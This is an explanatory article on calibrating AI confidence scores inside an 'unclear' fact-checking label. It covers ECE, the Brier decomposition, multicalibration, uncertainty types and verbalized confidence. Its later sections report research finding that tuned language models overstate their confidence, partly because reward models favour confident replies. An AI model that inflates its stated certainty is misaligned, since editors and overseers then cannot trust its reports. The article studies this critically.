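# Calibrating a model's confidence inside an "unclear" category

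## The "unclear" label and what calibration means

Many AI tools assign one of a few labels to each item they process. A claim-checking tool, for example, might compare statements with evidence and mark each one "supported", "contradicted" or "unclear". Items marked "unclear" can differ widely, because the label covers everything that fits neither of the other two. Designers therefore often want to give each unclear item a confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that a stated proposition is true. These confidences are calibrated if they match how often the propositions are true. Among items with a confidence of 0.7, for example, the proposition should be true about 70% of the time.

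Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 claims for a newspaper's editors and labels 600 "supported", 150 "contradicted" and 250 "unclear". This design is common. OpenAI's guide to building a fact-checker, for example, uses a language model that extracts claims from a text, searches the web for evidence and returns "true", "false" or "uncertain". "Uncertain" covers both missing evidence and conflicting sources. The guide's code also returns "uncertain" when it cannot parse the model's answer, so a formatting error gets the same label as a scientific dispute.

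### What ends up under "unclear"

Three of the 250 claims give an idea of the spread.

The assistant found conflicting evidence on the claim "The new bridge has shortened the average commute." The city's traffic office measured shorter journeys, but a university survey measured longer ones, and both sources are respectable.

Nobody disputes that 86% of the city's buses arrive within five minutes of the timetable. Whether the claim "The city's buses are unreliable" is true depends on what standard the reader has in mind. The wording doesn't set a standard, and more searching won't supply one.

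A clerk could check the claim "The council approved the stadium loan on 3 March" in a minute, because one line in the council's minutes settles it. The model lacks this fact because the assistant's search missed the minutes and the model never learned what they contain.

An editor would report the first claim as disputed, send the second back to the writer and look up the third, but the shared label doesn't help her tell the claims apart.

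Research datasets also mix these cases, but not all in the same way. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) uses one label, "not-enough-evidence", for claims where all the evidence is irrelevant and for claims where it is contradictory in some intricate way. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a method for tracing unsupported statements in model output, uses "Inconclusive" only when the source text is ambiguous or conflicting, and puts claims that the sources never address under "Not Fully Supported". The stadium claim would be "uncertain" under OpenAI's recipe and "Not Fully Supported" under VeriTrail's, so any statistic about an unclear category depends on which cases its designers included.

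Some researchers have split the "unclear" category. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. They used a separate label for conflicting evidence, which also covers claims that are technically true but misleading. In the training portion, 6.4% of claims received that label and 9.2% received "not enough evidence". Annotators had already removed most vague wording by adding whatever context a claim lacked, such as the place and period missing from "unemployment is rising". A live assistant has to assess claims that haven't been clarified in this way.

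In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned search-engine questions into claims, with wording closer to what a live tool would meet, and checked them against Wikipedia. For 15% of the claims, some sections of the article supported the claim and others refuted it, which happened when the answer varied with place or time. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States. An apparent conflict in the evidence may therefore arise because the claim doesn't specify a place or time, and the three kinds of unclear claim overlap.

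People also have trouble deciding which claims belong in the category. For *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that require several facts to check, another annotator relabelled 100 samples and matched the majority label on only 63%. Agreement rose to 90% when "refuted" and "not enough info" were counted as a single label.

### Why put a number inside the label

The practical reason is workload. If an editor needs ten minutes for each unclear claim, checking all 250 will take her more than forty hours, and she can check only about fifty in a working day. Deciding which claims carry a visible warning, which she checks first and which go to a specialist requires more than the label, because all 250 have the same one.

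The same need arises in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for AI tools that help people judge what to trust. One sketch describes software that highlights misleading passages as people read. It would choose what to flag by severity, how clear the flag is and how repetitive the flags become within one text. Confidence could be another criterion, but it could not replace the others, because a mildly doubtful accusation of fraud deserves attention before a very doubtful complaint about buses.

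A product's confidence layer is the part that computes confidence and decides what to show the user. Calibration only requires its numbers to be right on average. To be useful, they must also differ between claims that turn out differently.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Any confidence needs a proposition to be about. An "unclear" label leaves several candidates open, but for the arithmetic let the proposition be "this claim is true". Suppose too that the editors later do all the work, fixing the vague wordings and finding the missing records, so that every one of the 250 claims ends up true or false. A confidence layer is then perfectly calibrated if, for every value c that it uses,

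P(claim is true | confidence = c) = c.

In words: collect all the claims with a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of them are true.

The calibration condition applies to groups of claims. A single claim with a confidence of 0.8 turns out true or false, and neither result shows that the number was wrong. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. A real item has only one outcome, which doesn't reveal its underlying probability, so the paper uses simulated cases whose probabilities are known. Without known probabilities, researchers have to group claims and count how many are true.

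Suppose that the layer uses just three values on the 250 claims, and that 100 of the claims prove true.

| Confidence | Claims | Proved true | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with confidence on the horizontal axis, the share that proved true on the vertical axis, and one point for each group. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. All three points here fall below it, so the layer is overconfident that the claims are true. Real systems produce many different confidence values, so analysts first sort the items into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot each bin's average confidence and observed share. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten such bins plus an eleventh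 for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. Across the 11 models tested, average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one figure. Take the gap between confidence and observed share in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of items:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share true − average confidence|.

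For the table this gives (100 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.1) / 250 = 0.14, so the layer's confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average. ECE drops the sign, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Michael and colleagues also report the signed difference between confidence and accuracy.

ECE needs some care in a category of only 250 items. Dai and colleagues point out that errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, which leaves them out of the total. Chance can also raise ECE. In a bin of 50 claims whose true rate is 0.8, the observed share will fall between about 0.69 and 0.91 in 95% of samples, so even a perfect layer will rarely score an ECE of zero. When Dai and colleagues applied a related measure, which checks calibration within subgroups, to the true probabilities, they found a positive error at every sample size they tried.

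Pooling the labels is probably the more serious problem. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims have a confidence of 0.8 and that 80 of them are true, which is perfect calibration. Of those 100, 60 are labeled "supported" and 54 of them (90%) are true, while the other 40 are labeled "unclear" and 26 of them (65%) are true. The assistant can therefore be well calibrated over everything it checks but poorly calibrated on "unclear" claims, the only category where the editors need the number.

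Published evaluations may not help much here, because researchers often set unclear items aside. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because they had not decided in advance how to score them. Metropolitansky and Larson left claims judged "Inconclusive" (4% of one dataset and 8% of the other) out of their main comparison. They found that counting all of these claims as correct, or all as incorrect, barely changed the results. This supports their comparison but doesn't show how well a confidence score would perform on the inconclusive claims.

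### The Brier score and its three parts

ECE measures only how closely confidences match frequencies. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also rewards confidences that separate true claims from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each claim and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a forecaster worsens her expected score if she states anything other than the probability she believes.

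The table's layer scores 0.214. To see where that comes from, take all the claims with the same confidence c, and let f be the share of them that proved true. Their average squared error is (c − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term is the miss in the stated number. The second is the scatter that remains because each claim comes out as either 0 or 1. Averaged over the groups, that scatter equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)², where b is the base rate, the share of true claims in the whole category. Putting the pieces together gives the split that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

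Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability, the average of (c − f)², measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better and zero is perfect. Resolution, the average of (f − b)², measures how much actual outcomes differ between groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty, b(1 − b), depends only on the claims, so no confidence layer can change it. For the 250 claims, b is 0.4, so uncertainty is 0.24. Reliability is 0.022 and resolution is 0.048, which gives 0.022 − 0.048 + 0.24 = 0.214.

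The two terms that a designer can influence, reliability and resolution, may change separately. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, before and after seeing an image classifier's predictions. They began with a reliability of about 0.065 and a resolution between 0.047 and 0.059, out of a possible 0.25. In the group that saw the classifier's original, cautious probabilities, the reliability term fell by 0.020, a clearly larger improvement than in the other two groups. Resolution in that group rose by 0.010, which the researchers could not distinguish from the changes in the other groups. These novices had mostly learned to give less extreme probabilities, with little sign that they had become better than the others at telling the cells apart.

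### Perfectly calibrated and no use for ranking

If we replace the three-value layer with one that attaches 0.4 to every unclear claim, the new layer is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero, because exactly 40% of the claims are true. Its resolution is also zero. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) makes the general point that a forecaster who always issues the overall rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

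If the editor has time for fifty claims and wants ones that are probably true and can be rescued for print, the fifty with a confidence of 0.9 include 40 true ones. Under the constant layer she can only pick at random and should expect 20. Yet a team choosing between the two layers on ECE would pick the constant one, which scores 0 against the other's 0.14. The Brier score favors the other layer, which scores below the constant layer's 0.24, exactly the uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* draws the minimum standard from this, that a useful forecast has more resolution than reliability error and so beats the base rate.

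One fault is also easier to repair than the other. Once the editors have their table, they can relabel 0.3 as 0.2, 0.6 as 0.4 and 0.9 as 0.8. On these claims, that removes all the reliability error and lowers the Brier score to 0.192, though the correction may not hold for next month's claims. But relabelling a constant 0.4 cannot separate the stadium loan from the buses. To do that, the layer needs a signal that differs between claims.

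Designers usually try to get that signal from the model itself. One common method is self-reported certainty, where they ask the model to state in words or figures how sure it is. The other is agreement sampling, where they ask the model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. Each method gives a number for each of the 250 claims with little effort. Can the editors rely on either number, and will they still read it after months of frequent warnings?

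## What a confidence number inside "unclear" is about

A confidence number next to "unclear" has no definite meaning until the designers specify which proposition it applies to. Suppose the assistant labels the bridge claim "unclear" and shows 0.85 next to it. The number could mean that the claim is probably true, in which case the editor can almost print it, or that the label is probably right, in which case she has good reason not to. With "supported", the two meanings are nearly the same, because that label is right when the evidence shows the claim to be true. The label "unclear" leaves open whether the claim is true, so the two meanings differ.

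### Four propositions, four numbers

A confidence number inside "unclear" could reasonably refer to at least four propositions. The probabilities below, one for each proposition, are invented but plausible, and all are for the claim "The new bridge has shortened the average commute."

| Proposition | Probability | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| A reference panel would also label the claim "unclear" | 0.85 | The panel's label |
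| The claim is true | 0.60 | A later, definite finding |
| More evidence would settle the claim | 0.10 | A further search with a fixed budget |
| A randomly chosen reader would call the claim "unclear" | 0.55 | A survey of readers |

A reference panel is a group of careful judges whose labels serve as the standard when no single true answer is available. Judges who read both the traffic office's figures and the university's survey would very likely find a real conflict, so the confidence in "unclear" is 0.85. The claim is slightly more likely true than false, because the traffic office timed more journeys. More evidence probably won't settle it, because nobody recorded traffic on the side streets before the bridge opened. Only 55% of readers would call the claim unclear, because many judge from their own drive to work.

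These numbers don't conflict and needn't add up to 1, because they measure different things. An editor deciding whether to keep searching needs the 0.10. If she sees 0.85 and concludes that the assistant has nearly worked out whether the claim is true, she may waste an hour on a search that will probably fail.

The propositions also differ in how easily anyone can check them. If more evidence settles only one in ten claims like this one, only that tenth will provide outcomes to compare with the 0.60, and those claims won't be typical, since they are the ones that could be settled. This problem doesn't arise in the worked example of calibration, which assumes that the editors resolve all 250 claims.

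A panel can label any claim today, but its judges agree least on unclear claims. Metropolitansky and Larson measured agreement between their annotators with alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported uncertainty. They compare this with a later version of the search-engine claims collected by Thorne and colleagues, where alpha was 0.55 when annotators felt certain and 0.21 when they didn't.

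If the goal is to estimate what share of readers would call a claim unclear, the disagreement among readers is the thing to measure. The data for this often exist, but researchers tend to discard them. Thorne and colleagues collected five verdicts on every Wikipedia section that contained evidence. Annotators split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 sections, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on 6,248. The researchers then used a statistical model to reduce each set of verdicts to one label. That label can serve as a panel's decision, but it doesn't show how many people disagreed.

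The panel's label is probably the best default for the newspaper, because the editors can check it on every claim. The chance that a search would settle the claim should be a separate number, since it directly affects how the editors spend their time.

### What "unclear" is not

"Unclear" differs from abstention, in which a system declines to give any label because of the risk. A newspaper that fears a libel suit might have the assistant abstain on a fraud allegation that is 90% likely to be true, even though the evidence is fairly clear.

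"I don't know" describes what the model knows. It would be an honest answer about the stadium loan, but a panel with the council's minutes would label that claim "supported".

A neutral verdict means that a piece of evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. In the training portion of Thorne and colleagues' data, 62% of the evidence sections were neutral. A claim can have five neutral sections and a sixth that settles it, so one neutral verdict doesn't make the claim unclear.

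Fact-checkers define these categories differently. According to the AVeriTeC annotation instructions (Schlichtkrull et al.), many fact-checking agencies mark a claim as refuted when no supporting evidence exists, even if nothing contradicts it. One agency could therefore label an unsupported rumor "refuted" while another labels it "unclear". Because the probability that a panel would say "unclear" depends on the panel's instructions, the definition of the proposition should include them.

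Systems can also give definite labels to unclear claims. *OpenFC* (2026), which trains a model to search for evidence and check claims, reports that several strong rival systems rarely predicted "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". They were usually right when they did, but they missed most of the claims that deserved those labels. Some of the 750 claims that the assistant gave definite labels may also be unclear, and a confidence number shown only inside the "unclear" category won't help an editor find them.

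### Three sources and what to do about each

Even after the designers have specified which proposition a confidence number is about, the same number can have different causes. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of uncertainty by what a system should do about each.

The model may lack the knowledge to answer a question that has one right answer, as with the stadium loan. The system should then look up the answer or, if it can't, abstain.

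A question may have several valid answers. For example, a claim-checker might turn a claim into the search question "Which councillor opposed the loan?" when five councillors did. Any of the five names is correct, so the system can give one or list them all, and it has no reason to send the question to a specialist.

A question may also be underspecified, as when a writer calls the buses "unreliable" without saying by what standard. The system should ask her what she meant.

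The bridge claim doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It resembles a question with several valid answers, because two respectable sources support different verdicts. But the average commute can't have become both shorter and longer, whereas all five councillors did oppose the loan. More than the model's knowledge is incomplete, since the available records don't settle the question either, and the editor should report both findings.

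Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions to test how confidence scores respond to each source of uncertainty. They started with questions that had several answers and rewrote each to have only one. The second version asked for any one valid answer, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third removed a key detail from the single-answer question, so that nobody could answer it without a clarification. All 16 scoring methods did worse when uncertainty came from multiple valid answers or a missing detail as well as from gaps in knowledge.

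The models looked too uncertain when a question had several valid answers, because a model that knows all five councillors may give each name a probability of only 0.2. Underspecified questions made them look too confident, because they picked one interpretation and answered it, almost never asking for clarification. The five models included GPT-4.1 but no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so newer systems may ask more often. If an editor sorted claims from least to most confident, these errors would push the harmless councillor question towards the top of the pile and the bus claim towards the bottom.

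### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Much of the literature uses two categories instead of three. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the evidence and would remain for a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know or has learned wrongly. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express the split as an equation:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* || p).

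Here p\* is the true distribution over answers, which gives each possible answer the probability it ought to have, and p is the model's distribution. The three terms are:

- CE(p\*, p) = −Σ p\*(y) ln p(y), the cross-entropy, which stands for total uncertainty. It is large when the model gives low probability to answers that are in fact common.
- H(p\*) = −Σ p\*(y) ln p\*(y), the entropy of the true distribution, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty. It is zero when only one answer is possible.
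- KL(p\* || p) = Σ p\*(y) ln(p\*(y) / p(y)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which stands for epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one.

One of their questions asks for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimate p\* from how often English Wikipedia states the relevant facts, which gives 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. The aleatoric part is then

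H(p\*) = −(0.67 ln 0.67 + 0.33 ln 0.33) ≈ 0.63.

Suppose that a model gives Elsa 0.9 and Anna 0.1. Its epistemic part is

KL(p\* || p) = 0.67 ln(0.67 / 0.9) + 0.33 ln(0.33 / 0.1) ≈ 0.20,

and the total is 0.83. A model that reproduces 0.67 and 0.33 exactly has no epistemic uncertainty, but 0.63 of total uncertainty remains.

If Elsa were the only correct answer, the same output of 0.67 and 0.33 would have an aleatoric uncertainty of zero and an epistemic uncertainty of −ln 0.67, or about 0.40. The model's output is identical in both cases, so agreement between repeated answers cannot by itself separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

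The equation is exact, but its meaning depends on p\*. A model that gives Elsa 0.99 and Anna 0.01 has an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.89, even though both names are correct and the model will hardly ever give a wrong answer. The equation measures how well the model reproduces a distribution, which here reflects how often Wikipedia mentions each princess. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data. For the newspaper's assistant, p\* could instead be the share of judges who would choose each label. The designers would still have to name a proposition by specifying which judges and which labels.

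### Does vague wording count as aleatoric?

Researchers disagree about whether the uncertainty in the bus claim is aleatoric. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) count underspecified wording as a central source of aleatoric uncertainty, because the doubt comes from the input and not from gaps in the model's knowledge. Tomov and colleagues use the term only for ambiguity that no clarification could remove.

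Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the uncertainty is neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic. Given only the words it has received so far, a chatbot can't reduce the uncertainty they leave, which makes it aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask a question and learn more, which makes the same uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. They draw on an older argument from engineering that modelers use the two terms only to mark which uncertainties they intend to reduce. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that empirical studies of where models' uncertainty comes from have also found the two-way split insufficient.

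Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give very different results even in a simple case. Suppose the assistant has established that the minutes either plainly confirm the stadium loan or plainly rule it out, but not which. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means how strongly the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to its minimum if it means how many possibilities remain, because only two are left. Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may also differ little in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with many methods in which the two estimates ranked items almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

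They accept that the terms are still useful as shorthand and for choosing training examples. But an editor mainly needs to know whether anyone can remove the doubt. A reporter's draft and a 1950s pamphlet may be equally vague, but asking for clarification makes sense only for the draft, because the reporter can explain what she meant by "unreliable" and the pamphlet's author is dead.

### Estimating vagueness through clarifications

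A system must recognize that a claim is vague before it can ask for clarification. In one approach, a model writes several clarified versions of the claim, assesses each one and compares the results. For example, "The city's buses are unreliable" might become a claim about lateness, cancellations or the longest wait. If the results differ, the original wording is probably ambiguous.

Nahum and colleagues object that the answers also reflect the model's ignorance. A model that knows only about lateness may give the same guess for all three versions, which hides the vagueness. It may also give different answers to two versions that mean the same thing, which suggests vagueness where there is none. They therefore leave out the answers, group the clarifications by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. If three of four clarifications concern lateness and one concerns cancellations, the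 shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is about 0.56. If all four mean the same thing, the entropy is zero.

Across three benchmarks, this raised the average AUROC from 60.85 to 63.34. AUROC is the chance, given here as a percentage, that a randomly chosen ambiguous input scores higher than a randomly chosen unambiguous one, so random guessing would give 50. The new method also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. But it still ranks more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order, so it is too weak to decide on its own which claims go back to the writer.

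In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) keep the answers to find out which interpretations a particular model can handle. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They call this world ambiguity because the question has the same two answers whoever reads it. A model that has learned about only one of the films can't recognize that there are two answers, so its model ambiguity is smaller.

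They set three conditions for clarifications. Each must have exactly one answer, that answer must also be valid for the original question, and two clarifications with the same answer count as one. Their method, CircleClar, asks a model for candidate answers, has it write a clarification that fits each candidate, and then has it answer each clarification several times. It keeps a candidate only if the model reliably gives that candidate as its answer. CircleClar recovered the set of valid answers better than competing methods in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. A system can use the size of that set to help decide whether to answer, clarify or abstain.

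The two approaches differ when different interpretations lead to the same answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" might mean the building with the highest tip or the one with the highest occupied floor, and the same building may have both. Nahum and colleagues still count two interpretations, because the difference could matter later in the conversation, while Tang and colleagues count one. Tang and colleagues' rule seems more useful for a claim-checker. If the buses are unreliable by every reasonable standard, the editor can print the claim without asking which standard the writer meant.

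### Calibrated overall, wrong inside "unclear"

If the proposition is instead "the assistant's label is right", meaning that a reference panel would choose the same label, pooling the labels can also hide a large error. Suppose the assistant shows a confidence of 0.8 on all 1,000 claims. It is right on 675 of its 750 "supported" and "contradicted" labels, but on only 125 of its 250 "unclear" labels. That makes 800 correct labels, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall.

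The definite labels are right 90% of the time and the "unclear" ones only 50%. A confidence of 80% is therefore 10 points too low for the definite labels and 30 points too high for the "unclear" ones. An editor who checks only the "unclear" list would expect 50 wrong labels but find 125.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. They were concerned with discrimination. A bank could give every member of a disadvantaged community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but they would penalize every member who was well able to repay. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration within each group S in a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. For every confidence value c and every group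 S,

P(label is right | confidence = c, claim is in S) ≈ c,

within a small tolerance.

If the collection contains "unclear" and "not unclear", a confidence of 0.8 on everything fails. The assistant could pass with 0.5 on unclear claims and 0.9 on the others. That fixes the 30-point error but gives every unclear claim the same number, so the editor still can't rank them. A finer group would help. Suppose the search found no relevant document for 100 of the 250 unclear claims, and the panel agrees with "unclear" on only 20 of these but on 105 of the other 150. If the collection also includes claims with no relevant document, 0.5 on every unclear claim fails too, and the assistant has to use something like 0.2 and 0.7.

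The groups must be recognizable before anyone knows the outcome, so "claims that the panel will reject" can't be one of them. They must also be large enough. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound on the number of labeled examples required, adding groups raises the bound only slightly, but halving the smallest group's share of the data multiplies it by 64. They improve on this bound, but small groups still require many examples. A group's size also affects how visible its errors are. Dai and colleagues weight each group's gap by its share of all items, which would reduce the 30-point gap inside "unclear" to 7.5 points.

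### A claim on which experts split evenly

Suppose half of all economists accept the claim "The stadium will bring in more tax than it costs" and half reject it. If the confidence is the probability that a randomly chosen economist would call the claim true, the right number is 0.5. Calibration applies to groups of claims, so we can extend the example to 100 such claims.

A confidence of 0.5 for all 100 claims meets the standard for ordinary calibration, because if the editors ask one expert about each claim, about 50 answers will be "true". But 0.5 would also pass if every expert accepted the same 50 claims and rejected the other 50. In that case none of the claims would be controversial, and the assistant just couldn't tell which ones the experts accept. Multicalibration detects the difference only if some group in the collection separates the accepted claims from the rejected ones. If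 the assistant has no information that could define such a group, 0.5 passes that test too.

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) require the system to predict a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. The system should put all its weight on 0.5 for the disputed claims, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the undisputed ones. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all the items that receive the same distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution.

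To check this, the editors need at least two independent opinions on each claim. If experts are evenly split on each claim, about 25 of the 100 pairs will both say "true", 25 will both say "false" and 50 will disagree. If each claim has an answer that all experts know, no pair will disagree. The total uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69, in both cases. When experts are split, it is all aleatoric, and the editors should report a dispute. When all experts know the answer, it is all epistemic, and the editors should phone any one of them.

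Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a higher-order calibrated system's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over the items that receive the same prediction. The guarantee doesn't cover individual claims. Two opinions per item are enough for some measures of uncertainty, including one based on the Brier score, but more detailed descriptions of the uncertainty need more opinions. With three possible labels, two judges can produce 9 combinations of answers and five judges can produce 243, and the data needed for the paper's correction method grow at the same rate. The opinions must also be independent, so two editors who have already discussed the claim don't qualify.

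The probability that a panel would label the claim "unclear" depends on the panel's rules as well as on how the experts split. If five of ten experts say "true" and the other five say "false", the assistant's "unclear" label is right under a rule that turns ties into "unclear", but wrong under a rule that calls for an eleventh judge, because the panel will then return a definite verdict. The designers have to choose the rule before they ask a model how sure it is.

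## Asking the model how sure it is

Once the designers have chosen a proposition, such as "a reference panel would also label this claim 'unclear'", the easiest way to get a probability for it is to ask the model. Researchers call this self-reported certainty "verbalized confidence". Asking takes an extra line or two in a prompt and works even with commercial models whose internal calculations are hidden from users.

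### Three ways to ask

A model can give its confidence together with its answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used this method on 100 trivia questions. Each model returned a short answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in a single response. The newspaper's assistant would read a claim and the evidence, choose a label and write a number after it. In a variant, the model lists its two most likely labels with a probability for each, and the designers keep the higher one.

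The designers can also ask for the model's confidence after the assistant has chosen a label. In a second request, they show the model the claim, the evidence and the label, and ask how likely the label is to be right. A well-known version, P(True), uses the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next word when asked whether the answer is true. Many commercial services don't return token probabilities, so Meyer and colleagues had the model write out the probability instead.

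A third option is to have the model state its confidence in words. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had models choose among seven terms from "very low" to "very high", then converted the terms to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, so "somewhat high" became 0.67. Other researchers let the model pick its own phrase, such as "fairly certain", and then have to work out what number it stands for.

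### The case against relying on the answer

The argument against self-reported certainty runs as follows:

- The model generates the number as text, and nothing in that process checks the number against how often similar answers were right.
- Training can reward confident phrasing, whether or not the answer is right.
- The numbers bunch at a few high values, so they hardly separate one item from another.
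- The prompt rarely specifies which proposition the number is about.

If all of this is true, an editor who sees a confidence of 0.85 next to a claim marked "unclear" can't read it as a probability or use it to rank the claim against others. Some of these premises have stronger evidence than others.

### A number written like any other text

Generating confidence numbers as text doesn't by itself make them wrong, since models also generate their answers as text and many of those are right. As this suggests, though, the numbers also vary with things that have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

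Meyer and colleagues kept 99 questions and their answers fixed and asked again for the model's confidence in two equivalent ways, as the probability that the answer was right and as the probability that it was wrong. The confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers it crossed 0.8. If the newspaper flagged every claim below 0.8, a similar shift would change the flags on 10 to 23 of its 250 unclear claims. Repeating the same request can also give different numbers. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that repeated self-ratings by a Claude model had an average standard deviation per question of 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

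A model's stated confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with one option given as the answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When the answer seemed to be their own, models that stated a percentage were 18 points more confident on average, and models that chose among the seven terms were 27 points more confident. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

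The same experiment includes a check that works without knowing the correct answers. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. When each option appeared as the model's own answer, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the options came from the user, it was between 135% and 243%. The newspaper could run this check by asking separately, for the same claim, how likely each of the three labels is to be right. If the total is 200%, at least one of the numbers is too high, though the check doesn't show which.

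Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. This requires no extra resources and improved calibration. But the confidence scores for right and wrong options overlapped heavily, so an editor may get lower scores that still don't help her rank the claims.

A model's stated confidence may also drift in longer exchanges. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that it changed with the number of turns in a dialogue and not with the evidence, although mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

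### Training that favors confidence

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then tune it to follow instructions, often using a reward model that scores its replies. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that such reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are right. A model tuned to raise those scores would learn to sound confident.

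Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of their six models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised the ECE of the token probabilities by 13 points. Stated percentages also became less well calibrated in all six models. For Llama 3.1 70B, their ECE rose from 0.17 in the base version to 0.41 in the tuned version with its usual chat format. This is good evidence that tuning harmed calibration in these models, but weaker evidence that the reward model contributed, because tuning changes many things at once.

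Tuning does not always produce overconfidence. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 0.91, and it got 78% right. GPT-5's averaged 0.81, and it got 83% right, so it was slightly underconfident.

### Numbers that bunch

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to state its confidence (*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, 2026). The model used only eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and it stated exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. It used at most 12 values on each of the four datasets tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

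When many answers share the same confidence, a threshold must keep or discard them together. Discarding the 23.6% of SST-2 answers with the lowest confidence left a set that was 97.9% correct. Reaching 98% required moving to the next available threshold, which discarded 39.7%. The newspaper would have the same problem if 130 of its 250 unclear claims had a confidence of 0.95 and the editor had time for only fifty.

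Bunching can also mislead researchers who compare methods. A common score is the area under a curve. The system gradually discards its answers, least confident first, and the curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share discarded. The larger the area, the better the confidence picks out errors. When the confidence takes only a few distinct values, the curve has only a few real points, and researchers have to fill the gaps. Some draw straight lines between the points, while others hold accuracy constant until the next real threshold.

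The choice between a straight line and a step matters a great deal. Suppose the assistant gives 0.95 to all 250 "unclear" labels and half of them are right. Because the labels all have the same confidence, they can only be kept together, with an accuracy of 0.5, or discarded together, which counts as an accuracy of 1 by convention. A straight line between these two points gives an area of 0.75 and a step gives 0.5, so the straight line gives extra credit to a confidence that doesn't distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

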